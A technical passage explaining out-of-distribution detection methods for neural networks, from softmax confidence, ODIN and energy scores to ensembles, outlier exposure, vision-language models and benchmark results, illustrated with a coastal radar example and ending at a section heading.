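Papers also differ on which class counts as positive, which changes what a "false positive" is. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats familiar images as positive, which gives the definition above. If unfamiliar inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

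The two figures can differ widely. Suppose strangeness scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar inputs, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for unfamiliar ones. FPR95 is then 25% if familiar inputs are treated as positive and 61% if unfamiliar inputs are. The AUROC is 91% either way. Readers should also check the direction of the score, because a high value means "familiar" in some papers and "unfamiliar" in others.

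### Softmax confidence

The simplest score is the model's own confidence, known as the maximum softmax probability:

score = largest p(class *k*)

The detector flags inputs with a low confidence score. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs, even when it is still much too high. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but it was usually more confident on real digits, so the score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this method as a general-purpose baseline that is not easy to beat.

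A confidence threshold fails when the model is about as confident on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper text, then tested it on blog posts. Its average confidence on the blogs was 93%, and the AUROC for separating them from newspaper text was only 61%, where 50% is chance. The low boat that the coastal model called clutter with 97% confidence would also go unflagged, unless the operator set a much stricter threshold that flagged many more ordinary tracks.

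### ODIN

Liang and colleagues proposed ODIN, which makes two changes to this score. It divides every logit by a number *T*, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

p(class *k*) = e^(logit *k* / *T*) / sum of e^(logit / *T*) over all classes

Ordinary softmax gives a confidence of 99.3% both to an input with logits of 8, 2, 2 and 2 and to one with logits of 8, 3, −3 and −4. This is because it depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the next highest ones. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1,000 changes the scores to 25.11% and 25.18%. These scores depend almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the average logit, which is 4.5 for the first input and 7 for the second. The difference between the scores is small, but a threshold can still use it because all the scores lie close together. The new scores no longer work as confidence figures, so the system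 must keep the original softmax for its answers.

ODIN also nudges the input before computing the score:

new input = input + ε × sign(gradient of the log score)

The gradient measures how the score responds to a change in each pixel. ODIN uses it to change every pixel by a small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the score. Liang and colleagues found that this can raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. This step requires a gradient calculation and a second run of the network for each input.

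The main difficulty is choosing *T* and ε. Liang and colleagues tuned them using 1,000 images set aside from each unfamiliar dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives the original method a separate ε for each dataset. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) objects that developers often have no unfamiliar examples in advance. Liang and colleagues report that it didn't seem to matter which unfamiliar images were used for tuning, but the coastal operator would still have to find some.

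### Energy

According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later studies attributed ODIN's success to the temperature, which brings the score closer to the logits. Researchers then tried the largest logit as a score. Softmax removes the overall level of the logits, and temperature alone cannot recover it.

The energy score keeps that overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as follows, with the temperature usually set to 1:

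energy = −*T* × ln(sum of e^(logit / *T*) over all classes)

Familiar inputs should have low energy. It is easier to work with the negative energy, which at *T* = 1 is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, or log-sum-exp. Two sets of logits show the difference from softmax:

| Logits | Softmax | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 10.4 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 2.4 |

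A softmax detector must treat both inputs the same way, while an energy detector with a threshold of 6 would flag only the input in the second row. Liu and colleagues report a real case in which a network trained on CIFAR-10 had nearly the same confidence for a familiar photograph (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99). The negative energies were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

Softmax loses this information because the logarithm of its top probability equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp. In the table, that is 10 − 10.4 in one row and 2 − 2.4 in the other. The largest logit and the log-sum-exp both tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the signal.

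Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. However, if the top class is correct, the loss is 0.41 for both rows of the table, so training does not directly require familiar inputs to have large logits. Whether they do depends on the network. Kang and colleagues observed that signals shrink on unfamiliar inputs, which would often help an energy detector by keeping the logits small. But a disturbance that resembles a known class could produce large logits and pass as familiar. In Liu and colleagues' tests on images of textures, energy did better than softmax on FPR95 (53% against 59%, where lower is better) but worse on AUROC (85% against 89%, where higher is better).

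### Distance from the training data

A detector can also use the network's features, the list of numbers that the last hidden layer passes on for computing the logits. Lee and colleagues calculate the average feature list *μ* for each class, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. For a new input with features *f*, they use the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

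distance² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared difference from the average divided by the variance. A point one unit from the class average has a squared distance of 1 in a direction where the variance is 1, and 100 in a direction where the variance is 0.01. The second value is larger because familiar inputs almost never differ from the average by one unit in that direction, whereas they often do in the first.

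The method assumes that each class forms a single, roughly normal cloud of points, and that all the clouds have the same shape. It can fail badly when a class forms more than one cloud. Suppose civil craft consist of slow trawlers at −5 on some feature and fast ferries at +5, in equal numbers, so the class average is 0. An unfamiliar craft at 0 is unlike any known civil craft, but its distance from the average is zero, so it looks more typical than any trawler or ferry.

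*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports a statistical test on a network's features, which found that the classes were not normally distributed. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments with an ordinarily trained network, the Mahalanobis detector failed to flag between 6% and 84% of unfamiliar images, depending on the dataset.

Sun and colleagues instead store the features of every training example and score a new input by its distance to the *k*-th nearest one, with *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10. The craft at 0 would be five units from its nearest neighbours, so the detector could flag it. Because the score uses the 50th neighbour, a few odd training examples can't make inputs near them look familiar. If only three hovercraft were in the training set, this detector could still flag a fourth, as the operator would want.

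Sun and colleagues rescale each feature list to a length of one before measuring distances, so that only its direction matters. They found that distances between a standard classifier's unscaled features did not work well. The method has to store and search the training features, although approximate search software can search them in milliseconds.

Both distance methods are limited to the information in the network's features. In the coastal model, for example, the low boat's features may lie among those of real clutter. Either method would then classify the boat as familiar, and storing more clutter examples would not help.

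### Clipping extreme activations

Some unfamiliar inputs produce abnormally strong signals in a few units of the network. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, explain that these activations can cause over-confident predictions and distort the energy score. A method called ReAct limits their influence by capping each feature at a value *c* before the network computes its logits:

clipped activation = min(activation, *c*)

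Suppose a logit is the sum of four activations. A familiar input has activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and an unfamiliar one has 0, 0, 1 and 11. Their logits are 8 and 12, so an energy detector would probably rate the unfamiliar input as more normal. If each activation is capped at 3, the logits become 8 and 4, and the familiar input correctly has the higher one.

ReAct belongs to a family of methods called activation shaping. Others in the family, such as ASH and SCALE, remove weak activations or rescale the rest. These methods depend on how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs, which differs between types of network. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) note in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the case for SCALE assumes stronger average activations on familiar inputs, which need not be true of transformers. In tests reported in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and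 efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), ASH had AUROCs of 52% and 45% on two image transformers, even for far-OOD images. An AUROC below 50% means the detector tended to rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than images from the training classes.

### Which scores work far from the data?

Along almost any straight line leading away from the training data, a ReLU network's logits eventually change at constant rates, and its confidence approaches 100%. We can work out what each score eventually does in the same way.

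| Score | Behaviour far along the ray | Does the detector flag the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Tends to 100% | No |
| ODIN | Tends to 100%, but more slowly | No |
| Energy | Log-sum-exp rises without limit if the largest slope is positive, and falls without limit if it is negative | Only if the largest slope is negative |
| Energy with clipped activations | Levels off | Not guaranteed |
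| Mahalanobis distance | Grows without limit | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours, original features | Distance grows without limit | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours, rescaled features | Distance settles at a fixed value | Not guaranteed |

Liu and colleagues cite high confidence on far-away inputs as a reason to replace softmax, but the energy score catches only some of these inputs. If the slopes are 2, 1 and 0, a point at α = 100 has logits of 200, 100 and 0. Its log-sum-exp is 200, so the detector rates it as extremely familiar. If the slopes are −1, −2 and −3, softmax confidence still tends to 100% as α grows, but the log-sum-exp falls and the detector flags the input.

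Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because the change that drives confidence to 100% also triggers the detector. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so two logits can have different slopes only if at least one feature keeps changing. That feature moves ever farther from every class average, and the distance grows with it, provided that the covariance matrix has an inverse.

Rescaling the features removes this guarantee. The feature lists (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.6, 0.8), so an input can move away indefinitely while its rescaled features stay close to those of a familiar class. Rescaling made nearest neighbours work better on ordinary photographs, but it also discards the size information that would expose a far-away input. An operator could separately check the original size of the features or the raw sensor readings.

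These results concern very distant inputs, such as an echo strength far beyond anything in the training set. They don't show that Mahalanobis distance is the best score for moderately unusual inputs.

### What the methods of 2026 change

Recent methods still leave the trained network's weights unchanged, but they use more of its internal signals or measure unfamiliarity differently.

*Catalyst* recovers information that image networks lose shortly before the logits. Many of these networks produce a small map of activations for each pattern they have learned to detect, then average the map into one feature. Maps with the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 4 both average 1, although one has a strong peak. Hassan and colleagues take a statistic such as the maximum of each map, cap it and add up the results to get a factor γ. They then multiply an existing score by it, which they call elastic scaling:

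new score = γ × old score

Suppose a familiar image has a negative energy of 11 and an unfamiliar one has 8. If γ is 1.2 for the familiar image and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one, multiplying by γ gives scores of 13.2 and 6.4, and the gap grows from 3 to 6.8. The gains were smaller for near-OOD images. Multiplying by γ also cannot stop an ordinary energy score from rising without limit far from the data, because γ is capped.

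Hassan and colleagues report that *Catalyst* combined with ReAct reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 33%. This is a relative reduction, from 19.7% for the best earlier method they tested to 13.2%, or 6.5 percentage points. The 18% reduction that Liu and colleagues report for energy is in percentage points, from 51% to 33%, so it is not comparable with the 33% reduction reported for *Catalyst* with ReAct.

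Yahiaoui and colleagues divide the training examples of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every monitored feature in each cluster. These ranges form the cluster's "bounding box". If the ranges for three features are 0–2, 1–3 and 0–5, an input with values of 1, 4 and 9 is outside two of them. Its score for that cluster can be the number of features out of range, 2, or the total distance by which they are out of range, 1 + 4 = 5. The detector uses the lowest score among the clusters of the predicted class. Another version averages over all classes, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it.

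The boxes need less storage than a full set of training features and do not require the features to be normally distributed. However, they check each feature separately, so an input can be inside every range and still combine values that never occurred together in training. This is a concern for an incursion in a storm. Using many small clusters reduces the empty space inside the boxes but does not eliminate it.

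Detection also depends on which layers the features come from. On CIFAR-100, adding features from three earlier layers to those from the last hidden layer raised the AUROC from 83% to 90% for far-OOD images, but lowered it from 80% to 77% for near-OOD images. Early layers respond more to textures and edges, so they may help to detect a storm's effect on a camera image but not a new type of boat.

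Pasarkar and Dieng define an input's novelty by how much it adds to the diversity of the training data. They measure diversity with the Vendi Score, which can be read as the effective number of different items in a set. Two identical items have a score of 1, and two completely different items have a score of 2. Adding a third identical item to an identical pair leaves the score at 1, while adding a completely different item raises it to 1.8 in the version they use for each class. Novelty is the increase in the logarithm of the score, which is 0 for the identical item and about 0.59 for the different one.

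Recalculating the diversity of a large training set for every input would be slow, so Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the main direction of each class's features. They weight the novelty for each class by the model's probability for that class, and sometimes subtract a novelty score for the whole dataset. On ImageNet networks, the detector performed about as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it. Like the nearest-neighbour method, it rescales features to the same length, which discards their original size.

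Pasarkar and Dieng chose the novelty detector's three settings by testing it on images of random noise, which they acknowledge may not resemble the inputs a system receives in use. The coastal operator could tune the settings on storm recordings instead, but none of these contains a coordinated incursion, so they would show only how the detector responds to the weather.

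## What can different training or additional models add?

The detectors described so far do not change the trained model. If the model's features for a low boat look like those for clutter, none of their scores can separate the two. Developers who can train again may be able to change those features or add a second model that fails in a different way.

### Five models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities. Suppose five members of a coastal ensemble give one track these probabilities of being harmless: 0.99, 0.98, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.05. The mean is 0.61, so the track goes to the operator, whereas a system with only the first member would have dismissed it.

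If all five members had given 0.61, the mean would be the same, but their agreement would suggest an ambiguous echo. Here, most members are nearly certain and contradict each other. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.96 bits, with 0.25 from the members' own uncertainty and 0.71 from their disagreement. The disagreement is the warning sign because it points to missing knowledge rather than noise. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same distinction and calibrates the two parts separately.

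Members of an ensemble can disagree because of their random starting values, as a linear model shows. Suppose the output is *w*₁ × echo strength + *w*₂ × number of boats moving in step, and the second input is zero in every training example. Training then leaves *w*₂ at its random starting value. If three members start with *w*₂ at 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1, twelve boats in step add 9.6, −6 and 1.2 to their outputs, and the members disagree widely. With starting values a hundred times smaller, they would nearly agree, although they would still have had no training on groups. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses linear models of this kind and proves that in other settings disagreement can fall to zero while real uncertainty remains.

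### When every member makes the same mistake

Now suppose the five members give another track 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98. The mean is 0.98 and the scores barely differ, but the track could still be an intruder. All five members learned from the same 100,000 tracks, so they have the same gaps. If each one also drifted towards the label frequencies, as the networks that Kang and colleagues studied often did, all five would output "99% harmless". *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that members with highly correlated solutions show little uncertainty even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

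*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early test of ensembles on changed data. It compared ten-member ensembles with several other methods on photographs damaged in 16 ways, at five levels each. Every method got worse as the damage increased, but the ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration under heavy damage. Five members provided most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than a normal one, so the ensembles' extra size does not explain their advantage.

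In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) used the same approach with an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They also tested BatchEnsemble, a method that uses fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights.

| Method | Calibration error, familiar images | Calibration error, severe damage | Accuracy, severe damage | Disagreement, severe damage |
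|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3.4 points | 32.3 points | 55.8% | Not applicable |
| Full ensemble | 0.7 points | 20.6 points | 57.5% | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 3.2 points | 30.8 points | 54.7% | 0.008 |

Under severe damage, the full ensemble removed about a third of the single network's calibration error, leaving 20.6 points, which is still far too many for a system that acts at 90% confidence. BatchEnsemble was little better than one network because its members were almost identical. However, Zamyatin and colleagues used smaller networks and shorter training than the method's inventors did. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem in satellite and aerial imaging, where several output layers on one fixed network can learn much the same answers.

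Disagreement among models can still reveal changes that one model's confidence does not. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), severe artificial damage to brain scans raised the disagreement among three networks by 23–31%, while a single network's confidence barely changed. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that disagreement reliably signalled growing errors when networks predicted El Niño in a simulated warmer climate.

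Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, tested a five-member ensemble trained on CIFAR-100, using its average confidence to separate real photographs from random noise. Its AUROC was only 37%, meaning it was usually more confident on noise than on photographs. A single network scored 93%. The ensemble's members had extra training against deliberate attacks, so ordinary ensembles may behave differently.

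Polling several language models has the same weakness, because the models often share mistakes. When models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models could also have lowered the majority's score, so the 87% figure is more direct evidence of shared mistakes. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) add in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that disagreement cannot reveal errors caused by the limited capacity of a whole model family. They also find that ensemble members become less diverse the more training they share, but still consider diverse ensembles promising.

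Testers can measure this weakness using "wrong agreement", which *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines as the share of comparisons in which two members give the same wrong answer. Five members form ten pairs. If the first track above is an intruder, three members are wrong, so three of the ten pairs agree on the mistake. If the second track is an intruder, all five members are wrong, so all ten pairs agree on the mistake. The coastal operator should compute this figure separately for storms, because the models, like the sensors, may share more mistakes in bad weather.

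### Training on examples of strangeness

Outlier exposure teaches a network to be unsure. Developers collect outliers, which are examples from outside the model's classes, and train the network to spread its probability evenly when it receives one. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, give the loss, which in words is:

loss = cross-entropy on familiar examples + α × divergence from even probabilities on outliers

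The divergence is zero when every class gets the same probability. It is about 2.1 when a model with four classes labels an outlier as clutter with 97% confidence and gives the other three classes 1% each. The number α determines how much the outliers count.

The main objection is that the network learns only the kinds of strangeness that developers supply. Tang and colleagues measured average confidence with and without outlier exposure:

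| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 86% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 84% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 86% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 56% | 65% |

Outlier exposure nearly eliminated the over-confidence on noise, but it hardly helped with photographs of unknown objects similar to the known ones, and in the last row it raised the confidence. Detection depends only on how inputs rank by confidence, and that ranking can improve more than the confidence itself. In Meinke and Hein's tests of a CIFAR-10 network, outlier exposure raised the AUROC for distinguishing between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs from 87% to 95%. That result may overstate the benefit, because both datasets come from the same collection of 80 million tiny images that supplied the outliers.

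Tang and colleagues generate outliers instead of collecting them. They compress the training images with a neural network, find neighbouring regions of the compressed data that differ sharply, and blend across the border. They turn the blends back into images and train the classifier to be unsure about them. This lowered a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs from 86% to 65%, but raised its error rate on familiar images from 5.8% to 7.5%. When the two datasets were swapped, confidence on the unfamiliar photographs rose from 56% to 62%.

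*AOE* changes the labels instead. Wan and colleagues argue that giving every class equal probability discards information, because a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat. They divide the model's logits by a temperature learned during training and use the softer probabilities as the label. If the logits for truck, dog and cat are 6, 2 and 0, ordinary softmax gives the truck 98%. A temperature of 5 gives the truck 57%, the dog 26% and the cat 17%, which is much less certain but keeps the same ranking. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, *AOE* lowered FPR95 by 9.11 points for far-OOD images but by only 0.64 for near-OOD ones.

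The coastal operator would also have to choose outliers that belong to none of the four classes, such as whales and drifting containers. It should not use recordings of birds and boats in storms, because a model trained to be unsure about them would refer almost every track in bad weather. If the operator had realistic simulations of a coordinated incursion, it should give them their correct label, "intruder", instead of using them as outliers.

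### What the guarantees cover

Outlier exposure comes with no proof that confidence will be low on any particular input. Meinke and Hein provide one by adding two density models, which estimate how common a given input is among familiar examples and among outliers. The system mixes the classifier's answer with an even split over the *M* classes:

p(class *k*) = *w* × softmax probability + (1 − *w*) / *M*

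If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are treated as equally likely, the weight *w* is the familiar density divided by the sum of the familiar and unfamiliar densities. With four classes and a softmax confidence of 97%, the final confidence is 96% when *w* is 0.99 and 26% when *w* is 0.01. The most likely class is the same in both cases.

Each density model is a sum of 100 bell-shaped curves, and the outlier curves must be wider than the familiar ones. Far from the data, both densities approach zero, but the familiar density falls faster because its curves are narrower, so *w* approaches zero. For two curves with the same centre and spreads of 1 and 2, the ratio of familiar to outlier density at distance *d* is proportional to e^(−3*d*²/8). This ratio falls to about 3% of its central value at a distance of 3 and below 0.01% at 5.

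Meinke and Hein prove that, for any small number ε, there is a distance from the training data beyond which this model can't give any class more than (1 + ε)/*M* confidence, where *M* is the number of classes. With four classes and ε = 0.1, that limit is 27.5%. They also prove an upper limit on the model's confidence across a region around any chosen input. To compare methods, they took 200 images of random noise and searched the region around each for the point where a network's confidence was highest. For a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, all 200 searches found noise that received more confidence than the median real photograph, while none did for their own model.

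Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, avoid density models by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The logit for this class is a weighted sum of the squared features, with all weights positive, so it eventually grows faster than the other logits, which are weighted sums of the features themselves. Suppose a network has one feature *g*, the logit for "boat" is 2*g* and the extra logit is 0.1*g*² − 5. At *g* = 10, the logits are 20 and 5, so the network answers "boat". At *g* = 100, they are 200 and 995, so it chooses the extra class.

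Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network, confidence in an original class cannot tend to 100% as the input grows without limit, though this result alone would still allow it to settle at 99%. For ReLU networks, they also prove that, under a mild condition on the weights, the extra class eventually becomes the most likely answer as the input grows in almost any direction.

The extra class was trained on outliers. The CIFAR-100 networks were tested on noise scaled up 10,000 times, then on six other image sets, two of them noise. The figures are FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, so lower is better.

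| Method | Scaled-up noise | Other image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 77% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 60% |
| Extra class without the guarantee | 20% | 28% |
| Extra class with the guarantee | 0% | 26% |

The guarantee eliminated the failures on inputs very far from the training data. The two extra-class methods performed about equally on the other images, so the improvement there came from training an extra class on outliers, not from the squared features.

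Both distance guarantees take effect only far from the training data, so they are little help with near-OOD inputs. Real photographs have limited brightness and can never be as distant as scaled-up noise. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, Meinke and Hein's method separated random noise perfectly, but its AUROC for CIFAR-10 photographs was 80%, against 79% for ordinary training. A low boat whose echo looks like clutter is close to the training data, so a guarantee about distant inputs would not help to detect it.

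### Modelling what ordinary data looks like

A density model could also detect unfamiliar inputs by flagging those to which it gives a low density. Nalisnick and colleagues, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

Their explanation is that house numbers have similar average pixel values to the training images but vary less. In a model of images with 1,000 independent, normally distributed pixels, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of an image's density is, apart from a constant, minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. This averages −500 for ordinary images and −125 for images with half the spread, which therefore have a far higher density although the training set contains nothing like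 them. A blank image has the highest density of all, but there are vastly more ordinary images.

Ren and colleagues offer another explanation, that the background can dominate the density. They compare the density with that of a second model that mainly captures the background. In a radar picture, thousands of pixels of sea would outweigh a few pixels of boat, and a picture from which the storm had erased every small boat could look exceptionally normal. Meinke and Hein used simple bell-shaped curves partly because there is no direct way to control what more powerful density models do far from the training data.

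Developers can also detect unfamiliar inputs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. They train it on familiar data and flag inputs that it rebuilds badly, for example those with a large average squared difference between the original and the copy. The autoencoder can miss an unfamiliar input made of familiar parts.

DataEval, a Python library for checking data, includes reconstruction methods. Its guide *Identify out-of-distribution samples* trains detectors on the handwritten digits 0 to 7 and tests them on 8 and 9. A standard autoencoder flagged 27.4% of the new digits. A variational autoencoder, which compresses each input to a range of possible values, flagged only 4.8%, less than the 6.1% of familiar digits it flagged by mistake. Comparing features with their nearest neighbours flagged 37.0% of the new digits with the better of two distance measures.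 The detectors caught most ordinary photographs, which look nothing like digits. DataEval presents this as a quick demonstration with only three passes through the training data, so longer training could change the order.

### Comparing images with words

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images and their captions and can score how well a picture matches a phrase. To use it as a detector, an operator lists the known classes in words and flags pictures that match none of them well. The operator can also list things the system should not classify.

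Suppose a camera image has similarities of 0.30 to "fishing boat", 0.22 to "buoy" and 0.20 to "gull". CLIP multiplies these values by about 100 before softmax, so the confidence in "fishing boat" is 99.96%. If the operator adds the label "jet ski" and its similarity is 0.31, the jet ski gets 73% and the fishing boat 27%, and the system can flag the image. This works only for things that someone thought to name. It also does not transfer easily to radar echoes, because they seldom come with captions.

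Broad training also makes it harder to tell what is unfamiliar to a model. CLIP may have learned from thousands of hovercraft photographs even if the coastal system's own training set has none. When a detector flags a hovercraft, the craft is missing from the operator's list but may be familiar to the model. Many images in standard OOD tests may also resemble pictures from the web, so a detector that scores well on them may still miss a craft that nobody has photographed.

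### Following tracks over time

All these methods can assess one input at a time, but a coordinated incursion develops over many radar sweeps. A sequence model learns to predict each boat's next position from its previous ones, and the prediction error becomes the strangeness score. Software can then add up small errors that would not raise an alarm individually.

One standard method, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the scores. After each sweep, it adds the new score minus a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. With an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, a boat that scores 1.2 on every sweep stays under the earlier single-sweep threshold of 1.645, but its total rises by 0.7 each time and triggers the alarm on the eighth sweep.

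In the earlier storm example, ordinary tracks had an average score of 2 and novel tracks 3.5. With the same allowance, a typical ordinary track would trigger the alarm on the fourth sweep. Raising the allowance to 2.5 would prevent most of these false alarms, and a typical novel track would still reach the alarm level after about five sweeps. Waiting for several sweeps can therefore reveal some novel tracks that the storm would otherwise hide, provided that ordinary tracks do not keep the same high score from one sweep to the next.

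A group needs a joint score because a collective anomaly may occur even when no member is unusual on its own. Suppose prediction errors for a boat's heading have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and twelve boats in one area all turn 10 degrees further towards the shore than predicted. One boat has about a 16% chance of an error at least this large in that direction. If the errors are independent, the chance that twelve boats average an error at least this large is about one in 3,800.

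But wind and waves push all the boats at once, so their errors will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two boats, the chance rises to about one in 21, and the same turn is no longer strong evidence of coordination. The software must therefore learn how boats move together in storms, which requires storm recordings of whole groups.

A graph neural network can learn relations between boats by representing each boat as a point linked to its neighbours. An ensemble of these networks may add little warning that a prediction is unreliable. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained members made nearly the same predictions and kept agreeing under covariate shift, even as their errors grew.

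## How well do the detectors work?

A detector's results depend heavily on how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones. The table below gives figures from 2026 papers as FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones, so lower is better. The CIFAR-100 rows come from Wan and colleagues and from *TINS* (2026), which presents a method built on the vision-language model CLIP. For ResNet-50, the near-OOD figures come from *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), and the far-OOD figures come from Yahiaoui and colleagues for softmax confidence and from Hassan and colleagues for SCALE. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large image transformer, and reported the best one for each test set.

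| Familiar images | Model | Detector | Near-OOD let through | Far-OOD let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Softmax confidence | 55% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | *TINS* | 33% | 3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Softmax confidence | 74% (SSB-hard) | 51% (average of three sets) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | SCALE | 68% (SSB-hard) | 22% (average of four sets) |
| ImageNet | EVA02-L | Best of 21 | 17% (NINCO), 33% (SSB-hard) | 1% (iNaturalist plants), 21% (Textures) |

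The best detectors now detect nearly all the images in some far-OOD sets, but they still miss between a sixth and a third of those in SSB-hard and NINCO, whose classes resemble ImageNet's. "Near" and "far" are only a rough guide to difficulty. Softmax confidence did slightly worse on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones in the CIFAR-100 test, and EVA02-L did worse on textures than on NINCO. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a study of 40 detectors, found that changing the colour of an unfamiliar mark on an image can make it harder to detect. Detectors that use a network's features lost more performance than those that use its confidence.

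No detector is best in every test. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that, on ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance missed 63% of far-OOD images, more than softmax confidence did. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors with EVA02-L on 15 datasets. A version of Mahalanobis distance that first rescales the features to a length of one did best on seven, and six other detectors did best on the other eight. Picking the best detector after seeing the results overstates how well detection would work in practice, because an operator has to choose one before the unfamiliar input arrives.

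Many of these papers follow OpenOOD, a benchmark released in 2022 and updated to version 1.5 in 2023. It fixed which datasets count as near and far, and supplied separate unfamiliar images for tuning. On its CIFAR-10 test, softmax confidence misses 48% of near-OOD and 32% of far-OOD images. Results still depend heavily on the choice of datasets. For softmax confidence on ResNet-50, Hassan and colleagues report 65% on four far-OOD sets, while Yahiaoui and colleagues report 51% on three.

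### Familiar objects in changed conditions

In most of these tests, the familiar images look much like the training images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a full-spectrum test as one that adds familiar objects under changed conditions. The detector must accept those and still flag new objects. In the coastal system, the detector would have to accept a known fishing boat in heavy rain and flag an unknown craft beside it.

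*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a severe version in which every image of a familiar ImageNet class appears in a changed form, such as a sketch or an artistic rendition. Fourteen existing detectors had AUROCs between 50% and 69%. Energy scored 59% and ODIN 58%, whereas both scored 89% in the ordinary far-OOD test by Yahiaoui and colleagues. The gap of about 30 points only roughly measures the fall, because the two tests use different unfamiliar images and may use different networks. The paper's own method reached 80%, but its full version processes only about one image per second.

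Images corrupted with effects such as noise and blur are closer to what a camera records in a storm. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), seven common detectors averaged AUROCs of 63–72% on such images and missed 77–85% of the unfamiliar ones. If those rates applied to twelve craft of an unknown type in a storm, a detector would flag two or three of them. Even that estimate assumes the operator has set the detector's threshold using familiar images with the same corruption, which would require storm recordings.

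Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept changed conditions. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that it should flag them, since they can make the network's answers unreliable. Li and colleagues point out that developers design networks to give the same answer despite small changes, so using those answers to detect the changes conflicts with that goal. Either way, a good full-spectrum result doesn't show that the classifier is accurate in a storm.

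### Faults in the benchmarks

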